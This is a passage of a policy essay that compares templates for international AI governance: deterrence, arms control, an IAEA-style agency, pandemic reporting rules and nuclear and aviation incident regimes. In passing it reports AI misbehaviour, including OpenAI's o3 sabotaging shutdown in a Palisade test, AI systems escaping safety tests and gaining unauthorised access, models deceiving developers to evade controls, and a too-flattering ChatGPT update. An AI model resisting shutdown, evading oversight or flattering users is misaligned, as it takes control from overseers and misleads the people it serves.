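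*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A forum post, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. States would therefore keep testing each other and might miscalculate.

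Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argue that the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and that governments should take measures to make deterrence more stable. They are probably right about the threat, but that makes MAIM a forecast of how an AI crisis might start. The stabilising measures are the remedy, and they would need much of the same communication and monitoring as arms control.

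### The case against AI arms control

Arms control also has committed opponents. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the United States should deny AI technology to China and develop its own as fast as possible. They disclose that the AI model Claude wrote most of the article's middle section, which contains much of the argument about verification.

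One objection to the template is that AI is a general-purpose capability, so treating it as a class of weapons to count and cap is a "category error". Most of the scholars in Hatz's review would accept that AI is a general-purpose capability. But the conclusion does not follow, because a treaty could limit one activity, such as very large training runs, without restricting anything else.

Dodge and Hochberg also say that verification is almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could see. This is a good objection to inspecting models, and Fujimoto and Benz, who support arms control for military AI, concede that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector. Baker proposes checking the chips instead. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing power can't be inspected or capped either, but their own policy depends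 on knowing where American chips go and who uses them. They report that smugglers and cloud services already get around the controls.

They could fairly reply that export controls are useful even if some buyers evade them, and that Washington can impose them without China's consent. A treaty would require inspectors inside China, and *How to Catch a GPU* does not examine how the two countries would check each other's compliance.

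Their third premise is that China would cheat while American courts made American companies comply. Their main evidence is that Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War and that the Soviet Union and Russia broke arms control agreements. By their own account, though, other governments knew about the German violations and lacked the will to act, so Versailles is evidence of weak enforcement rather than undetected cheating. They also leave out the missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty, much as Truman left out the disputes that concessions had settled. Another forum post, *If you can't trust then verify*, uses the same history to argue the opposite, on the grounds that Americans made deals with Moscow for decades without trusting it.

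Journalists, courts and employees would make a secret American violation of a treaty hard to sustain, and China has fewer such checks. This asymmetry is a reason to demand stronger inspections, and to refuse a treaty if China won't accept them.

Fourth, they argue that China is behind and so would gain from slowing everyone down. But this depends on the previous premise, because a limit that both countries kept would hold China back too. China would gain on the United States only if it secretly carried on. The history of SALT suggests that the country that is behind may instead refuse to agree until it has caught up.

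Finally, they believe that the United States has a better option because it and its allies control the most important chips and chip-making machines. They cite estimates that this advantage will last five to ten years, but do not explain what should happen after that, or what the United States should do if its own models become dangerous in the meantime. Yet they describe a test by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. If the danger comes partly from the models, faster American progress may add to it.

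Dodge and Hochberg are most convincing about the present, because inspectors can't yet verify what most chips are doing and neither government has accepted inspections. Fujimoto and Benz themselves suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without setting limits. But even if signing a treaty in 2026 would be a mistake, preparing for one may still be worthwhile.

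### Mistaking an accident for an attack

The race, MAIM and arms control are all based on the assumption that the danger comes from a rival government. Policymakers who use this template are therefore most likely to err by treating an accident as a hostile act.

If an American company's model damaged China's power grid without anyone telling it to, Chinese officials who think of the Cold War would ask what Washington was trying to achieve. That question made sense for the missiles in Cuba, which a government had put there for a purpose. It will sometimes make sense for AI too. In November 2025, as Dodge and Hochberg recount, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its software in a spying campaign against about thirty targets. But when no government gave the order, looking for a motive wastes time and may produce a false answer.

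The remedies would then make matters worse or arrive too late. Officials who believed they were in a race would speed up their own work, possibly on models with the same fault. Those who believed in MAIM might consider attacking the data centre. Arms controllers would do less harm, but would propose years of negotiation while the model kept running.

The new US–China channel could help, since Washington could at least say that it had not ordered the attack. But Beijing would want proof, and the best evidence would probably be the company's own records of what the model had done. The company's engineers would also be the people most able to stop the model. The 1963 hotline connected two governments that commanded the weapons they were worried about, whereas an American president using the AI channel might first have to call the company to find out what was happening.

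## The International Atomic Energy Agency as a template for AI

People who want many countries to oversee AI together usually look to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rather than the superpower nuclear treaties, which let two rivals check on each other. The Vienna-based agency promotes nuclear power and other peaceful uses of the atom, and its inspectors check that governments don't secretly turn nuclear material into bombs. Since 2023 politicians and heads of AI companies have called for an "IAEA for AI", often without saying which of the agency's powers they have in mind.

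### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first American plan for controlling atomic energy went much further than the IAEA. Early in 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, concluded that inspection alone would not be enough if governments were otherwise free to exploit atomic energy. The committee wanted an international authority to own or run almost everything that produced fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Under the plan, the United States would destroy its bombs once the authority was working.

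Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to a United Nations commission in June. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He had added punishments that no country could veto. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied within days that governments should first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out controls. Baruch's sequence would have let the Americans keep their bombs while the authority was being set up, whereas Gromyko's would have disarmed them before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. Fischer, a former IAEA official, recounts in *History of the IAEA* that Stalin had already decided to build his own bomb and would never have accepted such a transfer of power. The commission gave up in 1949.

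President Eisenhower proposed a less ambitious plan in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly in December 1953. The nuclear powers would give part of their fissile material to a new agency, which would store it and supply it for peaceful uses. He hoped this would gradually shrink their arsenals without the mutual suspicion that a worldwide inspection system would cause. But the United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, and according to Fischer, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960.

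The agency survived the failure of its central idea because it also offered help with the peaceful use of atomic energy. Its statute, which 81 countries approved unanimously in October 1956, required it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it could, that its help served no military purpose. The negotiations took four years in the middle of the Cold War. The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* quotes an American diplomat who took part and thought their most significant feature was "that they succeeded".

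The IAEA opened in 1957, and at first, in Fischer's words, it "had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". Countries that supplied nuclear material mostly did their own checking or did none. The agency adopted its first safeguards (accounting and inspection rules) in 1961, and they covered only particular plants and supplies of fuel.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came seven years later. By then France and China had tested bombs, and Washington expected more to follow. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had thought eight new states might have nuclear weapons by 1973, including Sweden, Australia and Japan. Under the treaty, every member except the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China renounced nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, those countries kept the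 right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament. Governments therefore gave a much larger job to an inspectorate that already existed and had modest powers.

### How safeguards work

In a country that has renounced nuclear weapons, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The government declares its nuclear material and sends the agency the design of each plant before any material goes in.
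2. Plant operators record every delivery, shipment and loss, and the government reports the totals to Vienna.
3. Inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage halls, so that they can later tell whether anyone has moved the contents.
4. Inspectors visit the plants to count items, weigh and sample the material, and compare what they find with the records.
5. If they find a breach, the director general reports it to the agency's Board of Governors, which represents 35 countries. The board can tell the government to put things right, and it reports the breach to the UN Security Council.

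Each step can catch cheating that another misses. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms lists ways to cheat, such as replacing fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection. Borrowed material might fool an inspector who weighs it, but cameras and seals could still reveal that someone had moved it.

The agency's inspections work best where governments have declared their plants. Iraq ran its secret weapons programme alongside the sites that inspectors visited, and inspectors learned its extent only after the Gulf War. In 1997, governments agreed on a model additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to look for undeclared work, but only in countries that accept it.

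Countries with nuclear weapons face much lighter checks. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains that the five nuclear powers in the NPT let inspectors into selected plants under voluntary offers. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards only on particular items.

### The significant quantity

Inspectors can't account for every gram of nuclear material, so the agency needs to know how much missing material matters. It uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also estimates how long it would take to convert the material into bomb components. An edition of its glossary on the website of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, adds goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

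| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert | Detection goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | One to three months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to twelve months | One year |

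Suppose a store starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30. It should end the year with 90. If inspectors find 89.8, the 0.2-kilogram difference is far below the 8 kilograms that count as one significant quantity, and may be a measurement error. If they find 81, 9 kilograms are missing, which is more than one significant quantity, and the operator has to explain the loss.

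Fresh fuel for power reactors is easy to check because it comes in large, numbered assemblies. At 4 percent enrichment, 75 kilograms of uranium-235 is spread through almost two tonnes of uranium, or about four assemblies of a common type, and a missing assembly is hard to overlook. Plants that handle plutonium as liquid or powder are much harder to check. If a plant processed 8,000 kilograms a year and its measurements were uncertain by 1 percent, its annual accounts could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore need to check these plants more often and rely more on seals and cameras.

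The figures partly reflect what the IAEA can afford. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, and that if the IAEA did the same it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it does not have the money to do. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an analysis that would divide the plutonium and highly enriched uranium figures by about eight, to roughly 1 and 3 kilograms. The critics may well be right about the physics, but inspectors can use even a threshold that is too high to determine how accurately to measure and how often to return.

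### The proposal since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating a technology. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, recalls the testimony. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, soon backed a similar body for AI, but neither he nor Altman offered a detailed design.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would be modelled on the NPT, whose members may export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would sell large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the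 agency had found compliant.

A year later, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) used the same precedent for a very different purpose, to propose a "pause button" that would prevent training runs above a set amount of computing, partly through limits built into the chips. This proposal follows the IAEA much less closely than Belfield's does, because the IAEA had to promote the technology it inspected.

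By September 2026, the idea had reached heads of government. The leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passed agreed thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the non-signatories. The next day, heads of major AI companies also asked the United Nations for regulation, according to an Associated Press report on Slashdot (*OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

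Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's own director general, opposed global control of AI in a July interview with the Russian state news agency (РИА Новости, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026).

### Chips, training runs and copied weights

Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium, because both need scarce equipment, a great deal of electricity and large buildings. Most parts of the IAEA's work then have a counterpart:

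| Part of the system | IAEA | Belfield's plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declarations | Nuclear material and plant designs | Planned large training runs, large data centres |
| Accounting | Kilograms of plutonium and uranium | A registry of advanced chips |
| Seals and cameras | Devices that reveal tampering or movement | Chip features that reveal location or tampering |
| Inspections | Visits to nuclear plants | Audits of data centres |
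| Response to a breach | Report to the Security Council | No more advanced chips |
| Benefit of joining | Help with nuclear technology | Chips, skills and AI for public purposes |

One of the proposed chip features would let an auditor check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be no more than 150 kilometres away. The auditor could therefore notice if a chip registered in Frankfurt had moved to another continent.

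An AI agency could also define something like the IAEA's significant quantity. When Belfield was writing, 10²⁶ calculations had become a common threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 percent of that during real training. At that rate, a run of that size would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days, or 10,000 chips for about 290 days. Inspectors could therefore work out how many hidden chips would matter and how much time they had to find them, as the IAEA does with plutonium.

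The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and engineering that change slowly, and the IAEA's figures for plutonium and uranium have stayed the same for decades. Better algorithms would undermine a limit on the calculations or chips used for AI. If a dangerous model came to need half as many calculations, 5,000 chips could do in 290 days what used to take 10,000 chips the same time. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts should adjust the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing. An agency could do this, but its members would have to agree repeatedly on a number that determines which companies it inspects.

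The parallel fails once training ends. A finished model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned during training, and anyone with access can copy them. A theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves the store 8 kilograms short, but a developer whose weights are stolen still has them all, so no accounts can reveal the theft. Belfield therefore proposes concentrating on the training run, before there is anything to copy. After that, preventing theft depends on the developer's security, and Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company met the standard for reliably keeping out organised criminals, let alone foreign intelligence services.

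Private ownership of AI is a smaller obstacle to copying the IAEA than to copying a missile treaty, because IAEA safeguards already make a government answerable for all nuclear material on its territory, including material held by private operators. Companies can still do a lot to prevent an agreement. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons because they feared for their trade secrets.

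Membership is a larger problem. The Soviet Union was in the IAEA from the start, and after 1963 it cooperated there with the United States despite their conflicts elsewhere. Belfield thinks an AI agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility, espionage and China's resentment of the chip controls. Copying the nuclear system exactly would not solve this, because its strictest checks apply to countries without nuclear weapons. An AI equivalent would inspect countries such as Brazil thoroughly but let the United States and China decide what to submit for inspection.

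### Whether the risk is agreed

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the London institute Chatham House, argue that the IAEA rested on a fear that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown to be well founded. By contrast, they wrote, there was "no hard scientific evidence" that AI threatened humanity, and talk of catastrophe was distracting governments from harms already happening, especially to minorities and people in poorer countries.

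Belfield replies that the leading governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing each new model will produce the missing evidence. Röhrlich questions the history behind the objection. The founders of the nuclear system were as uncertain about their technology as policymakers are about AI, and several of them believed that nuclear weapons would spread no matter what they did. The agency opened twelve years after Hiroshima, so the shock of the bombing alone cannot have produced it.

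Some of the evidence has emerged since Afina and Lewis wrote. The leaders who signed the September 2026 statement said that AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. This does not show that AI could destroy humanity, but an inspectorate can be worthwhile even if the danger is smaller. Political agreement is harder to find, as the list of non-signatories shows.

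### Whether anyone can control the ingredients

Afina and Lewis also object that AI is software. Nuclear weapons require special materials that leave measurable traces, whereas software spreads easily, particularly when developers publish their models. Belfield accepts this objection for finished models but not for training, because training requires chips. Several steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country can't rely on a stockpile for long.

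AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) disputes the chip argument. It describes the nuclear system as "essentially an export cartel", which works only while its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Smuggling and better algorithms weaken that control, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own chips. Belfield had written a year earlier that smuggling was relatively small and that China was years, if not decades, from an independent supply. Belfield also concedes that the plan would be much less useful if developers no longer needed ever more computing power, or could spread training over many small sites.

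Both sides make uranium sound easier to control than it was. In October 1946 an American delegate to the UN talks proposed that the United States and its allies acquire so much of the world's uranium that other countries would have to "pay the price of admission" by giving up nuclear weapons. This is close to Belfield's plan for chips. The Americans, British and Canadians bought nearly all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc for several years. But the Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, although some American officials had expected it to need up to 20 years. In 1963 South Africa agreed to sell uranium to France without safeguards.

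Fischer estimated in the 1990s that 40 to 50 countries had the technical ability to make a simple nuclear device. Most had decided not to, often because an ally protected them or because having a bomb would have made them less safe. If Fischer is right, AI Frontiers is wrong to treat the nuclear system as mainly a cartel, and its objection is somewhat weaker. But Belfield's plan is weaker too, because controlling chips would delay countries without giving them a lasting reason to hold back.

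### A technology with many uses

Governments can single out nuclear material because it has few uses. AI Frontiers, like Dodge and Hochberg, objects that AI is general-purpose. It adds that AI's military value increases gradually, whereas even one crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position. It acknowledges that superintelligence might one day give its inventor a similarly sudden advantage.

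Belfield would leave nearly all of AI alone. Belfield and colleagues estimate that the chips that would be covered are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, and only a handful of companies can afford the largest training runs. Röhrlich adds that the line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology was never as clear as critics suppose, and most nuclear crises have been about where to draw it.

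AI Frontiers answers that if cheaper, openly available models are good enough for most commercial, criminal and military purposes, policing the most advanced ones won't achieve much. This argument is convincing for fraud or routine cyberattacks, but less so for dangers that first appear in the most capable models, where even a year's delay could give governments time to prepare.

The critics prefer other models, including the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires companies to test drugs before selling them, and the UN agency that sets standards for civil aviation. Afina and Lewis would also accept an international body that collects evidence, like the UN's climate panel. The September 2026 statement mixes these ideas, though its demand for tests before release draws more on drug regulation than on the IAEA.

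### Weak enforcement

Another critic, whom Belfield quotes, says that the IAEA has "already failed" as a model. Afina and Lewis also reject the analogy, but they call the agency's safeguards extraordinarily successful, apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. They credit the agency with helping to reverse several violations, though not North Korea's. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, and the country left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

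They cited Iran as a continuing success, but that success has not lasted. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. The inspectors had done their job by reporting what they knew and what Iran had failed to explain. But the agency had no means of making Iran comply, and Israel and the United States did not wait for the Security Council.

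Baruch had foreseen this problem, which is why he wanted punishments without a veto. In the system governments built instead, the United States and China can each veto action by the Security Council, so a report that either had broken an AI agreement would probably not lead to punishment. Belfield's alternative is to withhold chips. That might work on a country that imports them, and the prospect of buying them again could tempt China to cooperate, but it would not deter the United States, whose companies design most of them.

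### What a leader would be asking for

IAEA inspectors enter plants under agreements that governments have accepted in advance, and they have no authority to shut anything down. A president who calls for an IAEA for AI during an emergency is probably imagining inspectors who can arrive at a data centre and switch off a dangerous model. An international body with that power would be much closer to the Baruch Plan.

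The agency also took a long time to build. The first safeguards came eight years after Eisenhower's speech, and the standard agreement covering all of a country's nuclear material took about another decade. Belfield expects the AI version to take years or decades.

Even a finished agency might be poorly suited to a crisis involving a model already in use. Nuclear safeguards are meant to catch a country before it has a bomb. If a deployed AI model had damaged a power grid, a registry of chips might help investigators find out where copies were running, but only if it covered the right machines. Checks on future training runs would do nothing about that model. In the first few days, officials would need the developer's records, and government testing institutes from different countries could examine the model together. Belfield's plan begins with these institutes because several governments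 have already set them up.

Still, a weak agency can become stronger in a crisis. Fischer observes that governments with advanced nuclear industries usually kept the IAEA at a distance but gave it more to do when things went wrong, as after the Chernobyl accident and the discoveries in Iraq. They could act fairly quickly because the agency already had staff, rules and a board that included rival governments. A leader who first proposes an AI agency during an emergency will have none of these, and the negotiations will mostly serve to prepare for the next emergency.

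## Pandemic response and industrial accidents as templates for AI

Arms control treaties and safeguards inspections deal with governments that might cheat, but an epidemic or an industrial accident can do great harm abroad without any government wanting it to happen. An official who used one of these as the template for an AI emergency, such as an American model damaging China's power grid, would therefore ask what had gone wrong and where else the model was running before asking what Washington was trying to achieve. He would first try to notify everyone at risk, contain the harm and investigate the cause.

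Several recent proposals for AI borrow these remedies. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes rules for American AI companies like those for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) draws partly on international health rules to work out which AI incidents need an international response. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025), a report co-led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, draws lessons from the World Health Organization (WHO), the IAEA and the UN's civil aviation agency, but warns that governments cannot simply copy them.

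### How countries report an outbreak

The International Health Regulations have 197 parties, which must report outbreaks that might spread abroad. Governments adopted the current version in 2005, two years after SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, had spread from China to more than two dozen countries. The procedure runs as follows:

1. National health officials assess any urgent event within 48 hours. As WHO's *Reporting events* explains, they ask whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, and whether there is a significant risk of international spread or of restrictions on travel or trade.
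2. If at least two of the four answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. Smallpox, SARS and a few other diseases always count.
3. If WHO hears of an outbreak from someone else, it asks the government to verify the report, and the government must reply within 24 hours.
4. WHO's director-general consults the government and a committee of experts, then decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern".
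5. The director-general recommends measures, such as screening travellers. The recommendations expire after three months unless the director-general extends them.

Officials can report an event before they understand it. A cluster of severe, unexplained pneumonia cases qualifies for reporting because it is serious and unusual, even if nobody knows whether it is infectious.

Enforcement is weak. The affected government cannot veto a declaration, but every government is free to ignore the recommendations. WHO's experts need permission to enter a country, and governments face no penalty for reporting late. If a government refuses help, WHO can only tell other countries what it knows.

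Governments also have a reason to keep quiet. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days the United States, Britain and the European Union had restricted travel from southern Africa.

### What COVID-19 showed about delay

In late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, were treating patients with a pneumonia they could not explain. WHO learned of the cases on 31 December from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website. It asked the Chinese government about them the next day and got an answer on 3 January. Chinese laboratories already had the virus's genetic sequence, but other countries first saw it on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai published it without waiting for permission. China confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. WHO's expert committee then split over whether the outbreak was an international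 emergency, and the director-general declared one on 30 January.

Such delays are costly because infections multiply. If cases double every three days, a week's delay means about five times as many cases.

But late notification was only part of the problem. At the end of January 2020, fewer than 100 cases were known outside China, and most governments still did little for several weeks. The independent panel that reviewed the response called February a "lost month". Anyone who learns from COVID-19 only that China should have reported sooner will design a faster warning system but may not plan how people should respond to a warning.

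Containment also depends on how visible the danger is. Ortega cites Singapore, which began quarantining people within a month of its first SARS case in 2003 and stopped the outbreak within 11 weeks. Officials could find people with SARS in time because they mostly infected others after they were visibly ill, whereas people with COVID-19 often did so before they felt sick. An AI model that crashes the systems it runs on would be more like SARS, while one that quietly inserts flaws into other people's software would be more like COVID-19.

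### The amended regulations and the Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members amended the regulations in June 2024. They added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out the rules, though they made the committee "non-punitive". The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. Eleven countries had rejected them, seven because they first needed parliamentary approval. The United States objected to the amendments themselves, an objection that the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called misguided. The United States had also given notice in January 2025 that it was leaving WHO.

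The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that WHO's members adopted in May 2025, is further behind. It needs 60 ratifications, and countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) says they now aim to finish by May 2027, more than seven years after the COVID-19 emergency began. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators were still discussing what "pathogen with pandemic potential" should mean in September 2026. Negotiators of an AI agreement could easily take as long to define "dangerous model".

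AI negotiators might want to copy the way the International Health Regulations are amended. An amendment binds every country that does not reject it within ten months, whereas a treaty binds only those that ratify it. This would help with limits on computing power, which governments would have to revise repeatedly as algorithms improved. The process would still be slow, since the 2024 amendments took more than fifteen months to come into force.

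### Chernobyl and the 1986 conventions

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The authorities evacuated the nearest town about 36 hours later but told other countries nothing until the evening of 28 April. By then, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had found radioactive particles on their shoes, and Swedish officials had begun questioning Moscow.

Exactly five months after the explosion, governments meeting at the IAEA adopted two conventions. The first requires a country that has a nuclear accident to notify "forthwith" any country the radiation might affect, and to say what happened, when and where. Under the second, a country can ask others for experts and equipment, and the IAEA coordinates the help. The notification convention came into force a month later.

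Governments moved this fast partly because the accident had frightened them and partly because they could build on voluntary guidelines the IAEA had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

The conventions also required little. They set no deadline in hours and no penalty, and the country where an accident happens judges whether it could affect other countries. The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five nuclear powers promised to report those voluntarily. The Pandemic Agreement requires much more because it covers who gets scarce vaccines.

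Governments could perhaps agree just as quickly on a duty to report AI accidents, provided someone had drafted one before the disaster. They would be much less likely to agree that quickly on anything that made them give up money or an advantage over their rivals.

### Three Mile Island and peer review

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, began on 28 March 1979 when a valve stuck open. The operators thought it had closed and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, where operators made the same mistake but noticed it in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

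Ortega writes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reacted by stationing at least two inspectors at every plant and starting to calculate the probability of different accidents.

The electricity companies also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO sends teams that include engineers from other companies to inspect and grade each plant about every two years. It shares the grades with the companies' chief executives but not with the public, and the industry's insurer takes them into account when it sets premiums. Every company had a reason to care about the others' safety, because one more accident might have turned the public against all of them.

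AI companies share that interest to some extent, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict rules for everyone. But most American electricity companies had local monopolies at the time, so they lost little by letting another company's engineers look around. An AI company would be showing its methods to direct competitors.

Peer review also needed a regulator's backing. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but it was the NRC that shut the plant in 1987, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty.

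### Investigating crashes without blame

In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of such near misses. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

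When an aircraft crashes, international rules make the country where it happened responsible for the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered can take part. Investigators should send out a preliminary report within 30 days. Their only purpose is to prevent further accidents, so they do not assign blame or liability. In the United States, they work for a board separate from the aviation regulator, whose own mistakes may be among the causes. Lawyers cannot use the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, so courts must rely on other evidence to decide who should pay.

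AI incident reports have a weaker version of this protection. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) praises the principle that reporting a serious AI incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, because it encourages companies to share information quickly. But a plaintiff might still use what a company wrote in its report.

Ortega proposes letting a government agency examine the model and the company's records after an incident, and then order changes at every company with the same weakness. The agency might struggle to find the cause because, as Ortega noted in 2025, no tool could reliably explain why a model had produced a particular output. Investigators would mostly have to test the model from the outside. If the company had kept the exact version of the model and a record of its instructions, they could rerun the incident thousands of times, which plane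 crash investigators cannot do with a crash.

According to Hatz, writers who draw on nuclear safety regulation are mostly optimistic about adapting it to AI, but they see obstacles, including how opaque the models are and how much control tech companies have over them.

### What would count as an AI outbreak

The comparison with an epidemic fits best when the harm copies itself, as malicious software does. A fault in a widely used model is more like a design defect in an aircraft, because every copy may fail in the same way even though nothing is spreading.

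Gomez and colleagues proposed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Like the health regulations, their scheme includes a short list of events that always qualify, even if nobody has been hurt yet: a model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. They think an early alarm makes sense when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely, and when nobody can see both the cause and the damage. A developer might notice the theft of its weights but never learn what the thief did with them.

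Existing laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, developers must report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. Gomez and colleagues found one clear exception, for a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

Ortega's definition also covers near misses. Before releasing a model, a company would have to explain why it thinks the model does not threaten national security. Anything that later weakened one of the claims in that explanation would be an incident. If the company had claimed that the model could not help a novice attack the power grid, and then found that it had helped one, the company would have to report this even if the attack failed. Nuclear plants already report this kind of warning sign. In 2024 a Connecticut plant told the NRC that a backup containment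 system had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

The weakness of this scheme is that companies could avoid reports by making fewer claims. Ortega suggests the agency could review the claims before release and insist on some broad ones.

Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An alarm triggered by every such case would sound constantly. Gomez and colleagues propose a method used by banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set level. Epidemiologists do much the same, and the health regulations require countries to be able to detect illness and death "above expected levels". Before regulators could use this method for AI, companies would have to measure the same symptoms in the same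 way, which they do not yet do.

Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten incidents and found that five warranted an international response, two a lower-level alert and three neither. This small test depended on judgement. For example, they counted the harm to chatbot users as severe enough for an international response when they grouped the cases together, but acknowledged that it did not reach the required level in any single category of harm.

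### Whether anyone can isolate or recall a model

If a model runs only on its developer's servers, recalling it can be easier than recalling a car. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it made the chatbot too flattering.

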